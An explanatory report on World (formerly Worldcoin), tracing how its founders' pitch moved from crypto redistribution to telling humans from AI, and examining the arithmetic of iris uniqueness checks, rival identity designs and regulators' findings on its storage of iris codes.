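# World (formerly Worldcoin) and its founders' case for iris-based proof of personhood

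## What World is and how its founders' pitch changed, 2019–2026

World is a digital identity project that scans people's irises and issues each of them a credential meant to show that the holder is a human who has not signed up before. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, started it in 2019 with Alex Blania and Max Novendstern, and it was called Worldcoin until October 2024. By mid-2026 about 18 million people had signed up. In 2021 its founders presented it as a way to give everyone on earth a share of a new currency, and the scan would stop anyone from collecting twice. They now present it mainly as a way to tell people from AI systems online.

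World offers what is generally called proof of personhood, which is evidence that an online account belongs to a real human who holds no other account of that kind. In *Worldcoin*, a critical essay published in Citation Needed the week the project launched in July 2023, Molly White distinguishes four things an identity system might establish: that a user is human, is a unique human, meets some condition such as being over 18, or is a particular named person. World deals mainly with the first two. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, tests only whether a user is human. Uniqueness matters wherever each person should get only one vote or payment, because someone with a thousand accounts could otherwise take a thousand.

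To sign up, a person installs World's app, shows a code on the phone to a ball-shaped device called the Orb, and looks into the device. The Orb uses an infrared camera, a thermometer and other sensors to check that a live human is present. It photographs the irises and computes an iris code, a string of 12,800 ones and zeros, then compares that code with the codes of everyone already enrolled (the uniqueness check). If the person is new, the phone receives a credential called World ID about a minute later and, where the law allows, some WLD, the project's cryptocurrency. The WLD was worth about $42 when a reporter went through the procedure for TIME's *The Orb Will See You Now* in 2025.

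The World ID stays on the phone. When a website asks for it, the app sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The site can confirm that its visitor holds a valid World ID but cannot tell which one. The app uses the same method to show that its owner has not yet collected this week's WLD. A World ID verifies an account but not what it posts, so a verified person can still fill a page with AI-generated text, as TIME pointed out.

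People can get a World ID without an iris scan. By December 2023, those who had never visited an Orb could get a basic version tied to their phone, according to FF News (2023). Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* lists three levels in the 2026 system: a selfie, a government identity document and a visit to an Orb. Each company that accepts World ID decides which level to require.

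Two organisations run the project. Tools for Humanity, a for-profit company with Blania as chief executive and Altman as chairman, develops the Orb and the app. The World Foundation, a nonprofit registered in the Cayman Islands according to The Paypers, looks after the protocol, meaning the shared rules and software that the Orb, World ID and WLD depend on. The foundation calls itself independent. In December 2023, when the foundation was still called the Worldcoin Foundation, Fortune (2023) found that two of its three directors had been early employees of Tools for Humanity and that the third was not named online.

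### A currency for everyone

The pitch first became public in June 2021, when Bloomberg reported on the still-secret company. In an interview with Bloomberg, quoted by Gizmodo Australia, Altman said he had been "very interested in things like universal basic income", a regular payment to everyone without conditions, and in what would happen to global wealth. Fortune (2021) described the idea that month as resting on basic income and worldwide redistribution. The founders planned to pursue this by getting cryptocurrency to as many people as possible, using iris scans to guard against fraud.

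The company announced itself publicly that October with $25 million from investors, a valuation of $1 billion and an offer of free coins to every human being. According to VentureBeat, Altman reasoned that cryptocurrency was here to stay but had reached only about 3% of the world's population, and that a commonly owned currency held by billions could improve equality of opportunity. The Orb was meant to check whether a user was real and whether they had already claimed a share. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2021), in *Crypto project Worldcoin wants to give you coins*, gave the same reason for the scan and added that the founders imagined the system might one day support a basic income.

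Worldcoin also forecast that it would reach more than a billion people within two years. It based this on field tests, in which 25 independent operators with about 30 Orbs in 12 countries had been signing up around 700 people per Orb per week, and on a plan to send out 4,000 more Orbs each month once production had ramped up. At those rates, the total would pass a billion about thirteen months after full production started. But the forecast assumed that the factory would meet its target and that people everywhere would keep signing up as they had in the trial, where early users got the most coins and operators earned a commission on each person they enrolled.

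Neither condition held. White counted 346 Orbs in the world in July 2023. Altman was saying at the time that one person signed up every eight seconds, but White saw no evidence for this. Even if Altman was right, that would be about 220 people per Orb per week, less than a third of the forecast rate.

### The turn to AI in 2023

By then the pitch had changed. Cryptocurrency prices collapsed in 2022, and press investigations alleged exploitation and corruption in the project's trials in developing countries, both of which prolonged the test phase, according to Schwartz (2023) in *OpenAI's Sam Altman raises $115 million for Worldcoin*. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 Worldcoin launched World ID, which let other websites use its enrolment system to tell humans from bots. Until then the scan had protected Worldcoin's own giveaway.

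Blania began his statement on the funding round that May with "As we embark on the age of A.I." and referred to people "proving their humanness". Some critics said Altman was now offering a solution to a problem his other company was making worse.

Worldcoin launched officially on 24 July 2023, and the founders published a one-page letter that remains the most compact statement of what they were after. Blania and Altman (2023), in *Introducing Worldcoin*, named four things the project could do if it succeeded:

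- "drastically increase economic opportunity";
- provide a reliable way of "distinguishing humans from AI online while preserving privacy";
- "enable global democratic processes";
- "eventually show a potential path to AI-funded UBI", that is, a universal basic income paid for out of the wealth AI creates.

The older economic aim still comes first in this list, and the wording is cautious ("could", "eventually", "potential"). AI now appears twice, as something to distinguish people from and as the source of the money.

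### Did the AI argument come first?

The founders have since described AI as the starting point. According to TIME, which interviewed both men in 2025, Altman told Blania in 2019 that he was certain of three things: smarter-than-human AI was inevitable, and soon nobody would be able to assume that anything on the internet came from a person; cryptocurrency would be a massive force for change; and a crypto network's value depended on its scale. Worldcoin was supposed to combine the three. Tools for Humanity's June 2026 strategy paper, "The Simple Plan", also says that World was founded because the shift AI would bring needed infrastructure, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*.

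Outside observers have described the change differently. Schwartz wrote in May 2023 that the founders had at first positioned Worldcoin as a basic-income company, and that excitement over AI, especially ChatGPT, gave it "renewed purpose". White, more harshly, wrote that the project was first about redistributing wealth, then about bringing new users into crypto at the height of the crypto boom, and that it "pivoted" to AI once AI was fashionable and Altman had become AI's public face. Her sequence is a little too neat, since redistribution and crypto adoption already appear together in coverage from June 2021, but records from the time support her claim that AI came late.

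The founders have made two separate arguments about AI. The economic argument is that AI will take over work and concentrate wealth, so money will have to reach everyone, and whoever pays it out must be able to count each person once. The argument about deception is that AI will pass for human, so websites will need a way to check who is human. The founders plausibly held the economic view in 2019, since Altman had part-funded a study of basic income in 2016 and talked about basic income to Bloomberg in 2021. The argument about deception is missing from the 2021 record. VentureBeat's long article on Worldcoin mentions that Altman ran OpenAI but contains no argument about AI, and Quiroz-Gutierrez's article contains none either. In both articles, the Orb is meant to catch people who try to claim coins more than once.

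That silence is limited evidence, because a start-up raising money from crypto investors in a boom year had good reason to talk about crypto, whatever its founders believed privately. Blania says the audience changed. After ChatGPT, he told TIME, "Things suddenly started to make more and more sense to the external world." Yet launch coverage mostly repeats what a company chooses to say, and a company that saw bot detection as its main purpose would probably have mentioned it. The evidence about the founders' thinking in 2019 is recollection, published six years later, from people who benefit from appearing to have foreseen ChatGPT. Even so, a TIME newsletter repeated the claim as fact in February 2026, crediting the firm with having predicted "seven years ago" that AI agents would begin to overrun the internet, without citing any document from that year.

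Most likely, concern about AI and inequality was present early, and telling humans from machines became a public selling point in early 2023. The hardware made the change easy because the Orb already had to establish that someone was human and new to the system, to stop people from claiming a free coin twice. Operators of websites with bot problems want to know the same things about their users.

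### The American launch and the missed targets

The project dropped "coin" from its name in October 2024. Miller and Whitford (2025), in *OpenAI's Altman pitches own product as privacy solution for new AI tools*, attribute the change to a stronger focus on human verification. The project had kept its token out of the United States for fear of regulators, but it opened in six cities there on 30 April 2025, after the Trump administration relaxed enforcement of crypto rules.

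Even then, Altman gave more than one explanation. On 24 April he told a conference of privacy professionals in Washington that social networks were "overrun by bots" and that it would be nice to know when a post came from a real person. Within days of that speech, TIME asked him about the vision of 2019, in which AI would make it harder for people to trust each other online, and he rejected the framing. "It's not like, 'Oh, we've got to avoid the bot overrun' or whatever," he said, preferring to talk about the good the project could create. Then, on stage at the launch, he said the founders had needed some way of "authenticating humans in the age of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities). TIME's reporter suspected that his answer in the interview reflected his job at OpenAI, which was by then promoting AI agents, programs that act online on a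 person's behalf, and that may have made him reluctant to describe bots as a threat.

At the launch, Tools for Humanity aimed to verify 50 million people by the end of 2025 and to place 7,500 Orbs in American cities within twelve months.

| Date | People signed up | Orbs in use | Targets at the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 130,000 | about 30 | A billion people within two years | Quiroz-Gutierrez; VentureBeat |
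| July 2023 | about 2 million | 346 | 1,500 Orbs | Citation Needed |
| April 2025 | about 12 million | not given | 50 million people by the end of 2025; 7,500 US Orbs within a year | TIME |
| April 2026 | 17.9 million | not given | Most people in three US cities within 5–10 minutes of an Orb | Axios |

All the sign-up figures come from the company. By its count, World added slightly under half a million people a month between July 2023 and April 2025, and grew at almost exactly the same rate in the year after the American launch. Opening in its richest market did not visibly speed up sign-ups. To reach 50 million by December 2025, World would have needed close to five million a month. About 1.1 million of the 17.9 million people signed up were in North America, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Axios. Blania had conceded to TIME in 2025 that the pace was well behind schedule.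 TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026) reports that by November 2025 World was again naming a billion sign-ups as a goal and had reached less than 2% of it.

TIME's reporting in 2025 suggests that so few people had signed up because demand was weak. Hardly any websites accepted World ID, which left free crypto as the main reason to join. A student who had just been scanned in a Seoul coffee shop told the magazine, "I just came for the money." The company has put more emphasis on a shortage of Orbs. Trevor Traina, its chief business officer, told TIME in February 2026 that "We've been Orb-constrained", and that the firm would also offer other ways to prove that a user was live and who they claimed to be. The two problems reinforce each other, because websites have little reason to accept a credential that few of their users hold, and people have little reason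 to seek out an Orb until more websites accept the credential.

### Selling to businesses

World responded in 2026 by going to companies directly. In April it announced a rebuilt World ID and partnerships with the video-call service Zoom, the document-signing firm Docusign, the dating app Tinder, the login-software company Okta, and Vercel, which makes software for building web applications. Several of these arrangements were tests or plans. World's new case was based on deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of a real person's face or voice, and on AI agents. It argued that if software is going to book, buy and sign on people's behalf, businesses will want to know that a human is behind it. World also announced that people had used World ID more than 450 million times, a figure that Biometric Update later misreported as 450 million users.

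Two months later Tools for Humanity laid off staff, but did not disclose how many of its roughly 500 employees lost their jobs. TechSpot, drawing on a Business Insider report, linked the cuts to trouble with regulators and to the company's struggle to show that the Orb could earn money. It also cited an estimate by the data firm PitchBook that the company was worth around $2.5 billion. Investors had valued it at $3 billion in 2022.

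The Simple Plan, published the same month, described how World would make money. Applications would pay a fee to check a user's World ID, which would stay free for users. The company would shrink its presence in most countries and concentrate on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, giving priority to San Francisco and New York among American cities. It also planned to adapt the Orb for self-service. The plan does not mention a basic income.

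In July the World Foundation raised $52.5 million by selling WLD tokens to investors who agreed not to resell them for a year. The buyers received no shares in Tools for Humanity, whose own funding had reached $244 million by 2025. PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026) repeats the latest user count from the foundation's announcement, more than 18 million. If that count is comparable with April's 17.9 million, growth had at best continued at its old rate and may have nearly stopped, but the figure is too rounded to tell which.

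World also continued its work on finance. In September it launched a payments app called World Money, with higher rewards for people verified with World ID, according to The Block's *World launches 'World Money' super app with stablecoins* (2026). On 18 October Blania presented a version of World ID for banks and other financial firms, the first that World had aimed at a single industry. It bundles three existing products: the World ID app, the deepfake check for Zoom calls and the tool that lets a person's AI agent show that a verified human sent it.

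It is hard to say how much business this has brought in. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that the investment firms Bain Capital and VanEck Funds are adopting the technology and keeping Orbs in their offices to enrol employees. Abrams (2026), in *World launches World ID suite for banks*, reports that World called the two firms "design partners", along with OpenExchange and Outtake, and did not identify any bank using the product. Bain Capital also has ties to the project, since its crypto arm invested in Tools for Humanity in 2023 and bought tokens in the July sale.

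## The argument that only the iris will do, and its critics

World's founders did not start with the iris. Blania told an audience at OpenAI in late 2023 that a device like the Orb was the last thing they had planned to build, and that they settled on it after building versions of the alternatives. OpenAI published a transcript of the talk. Worldcoin gave the same reasoning at greater length in its white paper, and WorldDAO's *Solving PoP at Scale* is a copy of the relevant chapter ("PoP" stands for proof of personhood). The argument works by elimination:

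1. AI will pass for human online, so nothing that a computer can generate will show that a user is a person.
2. Websites will therefore need to limit how many accounts each person can hold.
3. Government identity documents cannot provide that limit worldwide. Blania said that 45% of people have no digital identity suitable for the purpose, and that governments might attack a system this important.
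4. Networks in which members vouch for each other break down once cheating pays, and AI agents will be able to build up false reputations.
5. That leaves biometrics, or measurements of the body.
6. Only the iris carries enough information to tell billions of people apart.

World's *Private Proof of Human* (2026) restates the argument and gives a reason for limiting accounts. Without a limit, AI agent operators could pay "human farms", similar to call centres, to pass human checks for them around the clock.

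### One comparison or millions

The last step is a matter of arithmetic. A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face makes one comparison, between the face in front of it and a stored record. A uniqueness check makes one for every person already enrolled. If f is the false match rate and N is the number of people enrolled, an honest newcomer gets in only if all N comparisons come out right. The chance of a wrongful rejection is therefore

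1 − (1 − f)^N

which is roughly N × f as long as that product is small.

The white paper's chapter on error rates, copied in WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, gives a false match rate of f = 10⁻⁸ for a leading algorithm from the Japanese company NEC when it compares one eye. With World's 18 million people enrolled, that algorithm would wrongly reject about 16% of newcomers. With 8 billion enrolled, each newcomer would match an average of about 80 strangers, so practically nobody new could join.

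Blania told the OpenAI audience that going from one comparison to N was "an exponential explosion in complexity", but the number of comparisons does not grow exponentially. The work for each newcomer grows in proportion to N, and the total number of comparisons, N(N−1)/2, grows with the square of N, reaching about 160 trillion for 18 million people. If f is the chance of a false match in one comparison, an honest newcomer's chance of getting in is (1 − f)^N. That chance does shrink exponentially, so Blania was right that accuracy becomes the obstacle.

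The white paper's solution is to reject a newcomer only if both irises match those of the same enrolled person. If errors in the two eyes are independent, the false match rate falls from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶, and a false match would be very rare even with 8 billion people enrolled. But the rule makes cheating easier, because someone who signs up twice escapes detection if either eye fails to match. If checking one eye misses a share m of repeat sign-ups, requiring both eyes to match misses 1 − (1 − m)², or nearly 2m.

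WorldDAO's copy compares three sets of one-eye error rates. One is NEC's, from tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Another comes from John Daugman, the Cambridge computer scientist who invented the iris code. The third is Worldcoin's cautious early estimate for scanning outdoors. The two right-hand columns below apply the formulas above to those rates, assuming independent errors.

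| Error rates | False match rate, one eye | Repeat sign-ups missed, one eye | Newcomers wrongly rejected at 8 billion, both eyes | Repeat sign-ups missed, both eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 10⁻⁸ | 4.5% | 1 in 1.25 million | 8.8% |
| Daugman | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.014% | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% |
| Worldcoin's early estimate | 10⁻⁶ | 0.5% | 1 in 125 | 1% |

Worldcoin reported that its own algorithm's performance roughly matched Daugman's figures. On NEC's figures, about one in eleven repeat sign-ups would succeed, regardless of how many people had enrolled.

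The case for independence rests on the iris patterns. Daugman's *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* (2023) puts the information in one iris code at about 245 bits, equivalent to 245 tosses of a fair coin. Codes from different eyes disagree on about half their bits, and fewer than one pair in a billion would disagree on less than 30% by chance. A system can therefore tell people apart even when the images are quite noisy. NIST's results from 1.2 trillion comparisons closely matched Daugman's predictions. Daugman also reports that a person's left and right irises are almost completely independent, and that identical twins' irises differ as much as strangers' do.

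Errors in matching a person's two eyes can be correlated even when the iris patterns are independent. The same device photographs both eyes in the same session, and drooping eyelids can hide part of each iris, which leaves fewer bits to compare. The false match rate also varies between people. Daugman found that the information in an iris ranges from about 225 to 265 bits across ethnic groups, and his estimates of how many people a system can enrol imply that false matches are nearly 60 times as common at the bottom of that range as at the top. Two people with low-information irises are more likely to match on each eye, so squaring the average false match rate underestimates the combined rate. If a false match on one eye raised the chance of a false match on the other from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, the combined rate would be 10⁻¹², and a system with 8 billion people would wrongly reject one newcomer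 in 125.

A second eye helps a great deal in practice. In May 2026, NIST published results for an iris algorithm searching a database of 500,000 people. When set to produce a false match in one of every thousand searches for unenrolled people, the algorithm missed 11.3% of enrolled people using one eye and 0.6% using both. But World wants a database thousands of times larger.

According to WorldDAO's copy of the white paper, face recognition would reject more than 10% of newcomers once billions had enrolled, even in the best conditions. But a 10% rejection rate with 8 billion people enrolled implies a false match rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹, and at that rate a system of World's present size would reject only about one newcomer in 4,000. Daugman uses a much higher false match rate for faces, taking one in a thousand comparisons as a good benchmark across images of varying quality. At that rate,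 a group of 38 people is more likely than not to contain a false match. Face recognition also fails on identical twins, who make up about 1% of people. The iris is clearly better for a worldwide check, but how soon a growing system would need it depends on which estimate for faces is right.

### Documents and vouching

The premise about government documents is partly right. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for use online. But although almost everyone has an iris, hardly anyone has access to an Orb, and World's 18 million users make up about 0.2% of humanity. Blania also conceded at OpenAI that the project had not yet provided for the small number of people whose irises the Orb cannot use.

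The white paper grants that a phone could read the chip in a passport and prove that nobody had used that passport before, without revealing whose it was. Its main objection is that too few people have such documents. It adds that people get new documents with new numbers over time, and that matching one person's documents to each other produces many errors.

Distrust of governments does not clearly favour the iris. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, pointed out on the day Worldcoin launched that a government could ban Orbs. It could also force its citizens to have their eyes scanned while showing the Orb a code that the government controlled, and so take over their World IDs. Buterin's *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023) is nevertheless sympathetic to the project's aim. He worries that without some proof of personhood, one rich person could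 always pretend to be ten thousand people, and that websites would fall back on charging money or demanding official identification. He names four main risks in Worldcoin's design:

- **Privacy.** Anyone who scans a person's iris could check whether that person has signed up, and the codes might reveal more than that.
- **Accessibility.** The system works for everyone only if there is an Orb within reach of everyone.
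- **Centralisation.** Outsiders cannot confirm that an Orb has no hidden back door, and a single dishonest manufacturer could create any number of fake people.
- **Security.** Criminals could hack phones, coerce people into signing up for someone else, or eventually print a fake person good enough to fool an Orb.

Blania said later that year that most attempts to fool the Orb had been crude, and that people had held up dogs to it. He expected better attacks as more money came to depend on the system. Buterin had heard a simpler explanation from the Worldcoin team and a rival project: attackers had little use for deepfakes because they could cheaply hire real people to sign up.

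Buterin thought vouching could take over much of the Orb's role over time, but not straight away. A newcomer has to know somebody already in the network, which could shut out whole regions, and a well-connected person could collect several identities. He proposed using biometrics to get started. A vouching network that began with a few hundred friends of its founders would be fragile, he argued, but one that began with tens of millions of people whom a device had already checked "could actually work". He still held a similar view after World's American launch in 2025, when DL News quoted him as hoping that one-per-person systems would merge with identity based on social networks.

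Blania told the OpenAI audience that he agreed in principle and had people working on the idea, but he expected AI agents to build up reputations so quickly that vouching would be "a losing game". He also said that teams at large social networks had tried for years to make such systems work, but the systems broke as soon as people could make money by cheating. That is a serious objection to networks open to anyone, but a weaker one to Buterin's proposal, for which neither man offered a test. In that proposal, the first people to vouch would already be verified humans with one identity each, and a network could limit how many newcomers each of them brought in.

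### Does there have to be a single system?

The white paper requires every option to give each person on earth exactly one credential. Adler and colleagues drop that requirement. The group of 32, which includes three people from OpenAI, endorses no particular design. They define a personhood credential by two properties: an issuer gives each person at most one, and neither issuers nor websites can use it to follow a person from site to site. The issuer could be a government, a charity or a company, and could rely on documents, biometrics or vouching. A state could, for example, offer a credential to everyone with a tax number.

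With several issuers, one person could hold several credentials, but not hundreds. A website that accepted three issuers and allowed one account per credential would face at most three accounts per person. Adler and colleagues accept that weakness because they think a single issuer would have too much power. People who objected to its methods would have to accept them or be left out, and anyone who lost a credential would have no other issuer to turn to. Jain, Vance-Law and colleagues (2023), in *AI and Democracy's Digital Identity Crisis*, also prefer to combine several kinds of evidence. They warn that people can change a leaked password but not leaked biometrics.

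Whether this answers World's argument depends on what the credential is for. A social network trying to stop someone from running 10,000 fake accounts can tolerate three per person. But the same leeway would let some people collect a basic income three times, or vote three times. The case for a single worldwide check is therefore strongest for handing out money, the founders' original purpose, and weaker for fighting bots, which they now emphasise.

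### Selling and lending a World ID

World checks that a person is unique only at sign-up. Afterwards, whoever controls the phone could control the World ID. Buterin reported in 2023 that people already seemed to be selling their IDs, which they could do by showing the Orb a code from the buyer's phone. He suggested letting people return to an Orb and cancel their old ID, so that no buyer could rely on keeping one. That would require Orbs close to where people live, and it would not stop people from renting out an ID for a few hours.

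Worldcoin's answer was Face Auth. Under the plan described in WorldDAO's *World ID*, the Orb makes a record of the person's face at sign-up, signs and encrypts it, and sends it to the person's phone. When the person later uses the World ID, the phone takes a selfie and compares it with the record. A face carries enough information for this because the phone makes only one comparison, as in unlocking a phone by face.

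Blania told OpenAI that Face Auth prevents selling, but he conceded that attackers could get around it with emulators, programs that imitate a phone. He said there was "only so much security it gives" and that users would probably have to reset their credential about once a year. The white paper explains that nobody can be sure that a user's phone is running the right software or that its camera feed is real. It recommends Face Auth only for lower-stakes uses. For anything more important, the user would go back to an Orb for another iris scan.

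World has since drafted another design, which *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes as matching faces inside a protected part of a cloud server. The check would no longer depend on matching software on the user's phone, but images of the face would have to leave the phone.

Neither design stops a willing owner from taking the selfie and then handing the account to a bot. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to do this on a large scale wherever a website lets one credential open many accounts. A strict limit makes the farms more expensive to run, because if a site allows only one account per World ID, someone who wants a thousand accounts has to recruit a thousand verified people.

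### What World's newer products check

The elimination argument is about whether a user is a unique human. Several of World's current products instead check whether the user is human at all, or is the same human as before.

| Product | What it checks | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| World ID from an Orb | The newcomer's irises against everyone enrolled | Is this a unique human? |
| Face Auth | A selfie against the face the Orb recorded | Is this the same human as before? |
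| World ID for Zoom | The face on the call against a new selfie and the face the Orb recorded | Is this the same human as before? |
| Selfie Check | A live face, using an ordinary phone | Is this a human? |
| World ID for Agents | Whether a verified person stands behind an AI agent | Is there a unique human behind this? |

When Zoom demonstrated its version, its chief executive appeared with a verification mark beside several fake Blanias, according to the newsletter *Prevent Double Human*. The product addresses a real danger, since a deepfake of a finance director could persuade staff to transfer money. But whether the director has signed up twice does not matter for this purpose. The check needs a trustworthy picture of the right face, and the match does not use the iris. The Orb is useful here as a camera that is hard to fool. An employer that photographed its staff in person could supply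 a similar picture.

Selfie Check does not use the Orb. It is hard to reconcile with World's warning, in the March 2026 post, that face-based uniqueness checks are inaccurate and open to spoofing. Buterin predicted in 2023 that biometric checks on ordinary devices might stay secure for only another year or two. A selfie may still be enough for a website that wants to hinder bots a little, but it is weak evidence that each account belongs to a different person.

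World also accepts the documents that the elimination argument rules out, but treats them as weaker evidence of uniqueness, according to Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*.

The agent product stays closest to the founders' argument. Blania said in 2023 that World ID would put "a cap" on how many agents each person could use, rather than keep agents off websites. Adler and colleagues similarly suggest that a website could use personhood credentials to let a person vouch for an agent, and withdraw that right if the agent caused harm, without learning the person's name. The cap works only if people cannot easily get more credentials, so uniqueness matters here. But a site that wants to stop one person from sending thousands of agents could accept credentials from several issuers and would not need an iris scan.

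World can offer these weaker checks and still maintain that only the iris can establish uniqueness among billions of people, and the error rates largely support that narrower claim. But the weaker checks undermine the broader claim that the internet as a whole needs iris scans, because a business that accepts a selfie or a passport has decided it can do without the Orb. The iris is hard to replace only where a service must give each person in the world exactly one of something and cannot rely on governments to count them. The clearest example so far is World's own distribution of WLD.

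## What happens to the iris data, and why regulators intervened

To check that nobody signs up twice, World must keep some data from everyone who has already signed up. World says this data is anonymous. It has rebuilt its storage system since 2023, partly because a regulator found the original unsafe, but many objections to the project have little to do with storage.

### From the eye to the database

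To make an iris code, the Orb runs a filter over its picture of the iris, sorts the points of the result into four classes, and records the classes as ones and zeros. This deliberately discards part of the image so that two pictures of the same eye taken at slightly different angles still give similar codes. The Orb also makes a mask marking the bits to ignore because an eyelash or eyelid was in the way. It sends a signed and encrypted copy of the person's data to their phone and deletes its own. In 2023, users could also agree to let the company keep the images for product development, which might spare them another visit to an Orb if the algorithm changed.

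That system, which launched on 24 July 2023, sent every iris code to one central database on Amazon's cloud servers. The codes had no names attached, but they were stored in plain text, so anyone who gained access to the database could read them. TACEO, a cryptography company that helped build the replacement, cites the cryptographer Matthew Green's warning that a large collection of iris codes has value and carries risks even without names.

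Bavaria's data protection authority for private companies, BayLDA (2025), led the European investigation. It told Worldcoin in December 2023 that its protection of iris data was inadequate, and later issued a formal reprimand for the period up to 14 May 2024. The finding concerned the risk of a theft, not an actual one. BayLDA argued that firewalls and access controls do not help if an attacker gets past them or a government orders the company to hand over the iris codes, and that people cannot replace their irises. Since a person who signs up at 18 might live for another 80 years, it considered threats as far ahead as 2100. A thief might reconstruct parts of the iris image, link someone's records across biometric systems, or list the person's code as a wanted criminal's in another country's search system. The foundation replied that a large-scale theft was unrealistic and that its security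 went far beyond industry standards.

### Computing on data that nobody can read

In May 2024 the Worldcoin Foundation announced that it had moved the iris codes to a new system and deleted the old one. BayLDA had not yet been able to verify the deletion when it issued its order that December.

The new system uses secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate with data that none of them can read. For example, to split the secret bit 1 between Anna and Ben, a computer gives Anna a random digit, say 7. It gives Ben the digit that makes the total end in 1, which is 4, since 7 + 4 = 11. If the secret bit had been 0, Ben would have received 3. Because Anna's digit is random, neither digit alone reveals anything about the bit, but Anna and Ben can recover it by adding their digits.

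They can also add secrets without learning them. Suppose Anna and Ben hold 2 and 8 as shares of a second bit, 0. Anna adds 7 and 2 to get 9. Ben adds 4 and 8 and keeps the last digit, 2. Their results total 11, which ends in 1, the sum of the two bits.

Multiplying two shared secrets is harder, because the parties have to exchange messages, and comparing two iris codes takes 12,800 multiplications. Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale MPC*, found an efficient way to do it. They write a visible 1 as −1, a visible 0 as +1 and a hidden bit as 0, then multiply the two codes position by position and add up the results. Each agreement contributes +1, each disagreement −1 and each hidden position nothing. If m positions are visible in both codes and d of them disagree, the total is m − 2d. The codes match if the proportion that disagree, d/m, is below a threshold t, which is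 the same as

m − 2d > (1 − 2t)m

With three parties, the size of the messages needed to compute this total does not grow with the length of the codes. For a million stored codes, the data exchanged at this step falls from about 3 GB to 2 MB. The parties then jointly compare each total with the threshold, and can combine the results to reveal only whether anyone matched.

Bloemen and colleagues gave each party eight high-end graphics processors. The system compared 32 people with a database of 4.2 million entries in just under two seconds. It made 4.29 billion comparisons a second, because it checks both of a person's eyes at 31 slightly different rotations. On a single processor core, the new protocol makes 690,000 comparisons a second. An earlier system, designed to stop people from registering twice for humanitarian aid, made about 400 a second on encrypted codes. With World's 18 million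 users in the database, the same hardware would check roughly four people a second. World would need more machines to reach the paper's target of ten, but cost no longer rules out a private check.

The privacy guarantee depends on the parties not colluding, because any two of the three could combine their shares and rebuild every iris code. It also assumes that each party follows the protocol, even if it is curious about the data. Two of the five authors worked for the Worldcoin Foundation, which helped fund the research, but the paper states both assumptions and the code is public.

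Wang and colleagues raise a problem with uniqueness rather than privacy. They found nothing in World's published design that would let an outsider confirm that the system stored the same code it checked. If an operator stored something else, the person could sign up again.

### Who holds the shares

The version that went live in May 2024 was weaker than the three-party design. It split the codes between two companies, Tools for Humanity's German subsidiary and the foundation's own. Each new user's iris code still reached both in readable form during the check, and both used Amazon's cloud. A second version used three parties, according to Least Authority's *World* (2024), a notice of a security audit finished that November.

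In June 2025 World brought in outside institutions to run the computers, and neither the World Foundation nor Tools for Humanity now runs any of them. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* names the blockchain company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean research university KAIST and a centre at the University of California, Berkeley. This is a substantial improvement, because rebuilding the iris codes would now take collusion between institutions with their own reputations to protect, or break-ins at more than one of them. The new version also encrypts the masks, which the parties could previously read. World still described its system as a multi-party one in February 2026, according to Biometric Update.

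The draft design that Wang and colleagues describe for re-checking returning users' faces in the cloud would give up some of that protection, because privacy would depend on one piece of secure hardware instead of several parties staying separate. According to Bloemen and colleagues, the designers of the earlier humanitarian-aid system also tested a version using such hardware, and they acknowledge that attacks regularly break the hardware's security.

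### What better cryptography can answer

Splitting the codes answers the complaint about plain-text storage, but regulators and courts have objected on other legal grounds as well.

| Legal ground | Findings | Could better cryptography answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Bavaria: iris codes stored in plain text | Yes, if the holders of the shares are independent |
| Deletion and withdrawal | Bavaria, Spain, Portugal: users could not take back their data or consent | Not while the system recognises people who return |
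| Necessity | Hong Kong: collection "unnecessary and excessive" | Partly: it can limit what World stores, but not what the Orb photographs |
| Free and informed consent | Kenya, the Philippines, Brazil: payment for scans; Spain: too little information | No |
| Protection of children | Spain, Portugal: scans of minors | No, this needs age checks |

### Can anyone leave?

Users who ask Tools for Humanity to delete their iris data lose the copy on their phone, but the shares remain. TIME's reporter discovered this weeks after his scan, and found that an Orb would still recognise him if he went back. The company says that because the shares are anonymous, they are no longer his personal data and he has no right to have them deleted.

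For about five weeks, from 2 April to 8 May 2024, Worldcoin let users "unverify" themselves and have their iris codes deleted. The foundation told BayLDA that it ended this option when it replaced the codes with shares, which protect privacy better. Its reason was that it had no duty to delete data that was not personal.

BayLDA rejected the claim of anonymity. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, data can be personal without a name if it singles out one individual. The shares exist to single people out, so that the system can recognise a returning person and refuse them a second World ID and another payment. In BayLDA's view, splitting the code into shares had only added steps to the calculation.

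BayLDA also argued that the foundation could recombine the shares, since both companies holding them had to follow its instructions. The foundation pointed to contracts that penalised recombining them, but BayLDA answered that the foundation could change its instructions or waive the penalty. The move to universities weakens this second argument, and BayLDA accepted that an independent party acting on its own authority might make a difference. The argument from purpose still applies, because the new system also has to recognise people who come back.

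Damien Kieran, the chief privacy officer of Tools for Humanity, told TIME that full deletion would destroy the principle of one ID per person. People banned from a website could delete their data and return under a new World ID, or collect their WLD, delete their data and collect again. BayLDA accepted that the foundation had a legitimate interest in preventing this, but thought that storing the data for a limited time would protect the foundation's money. It reasoned that with WLD at about $2, nobody would see repeat sign-ups as a source of income if they had to wait in between.

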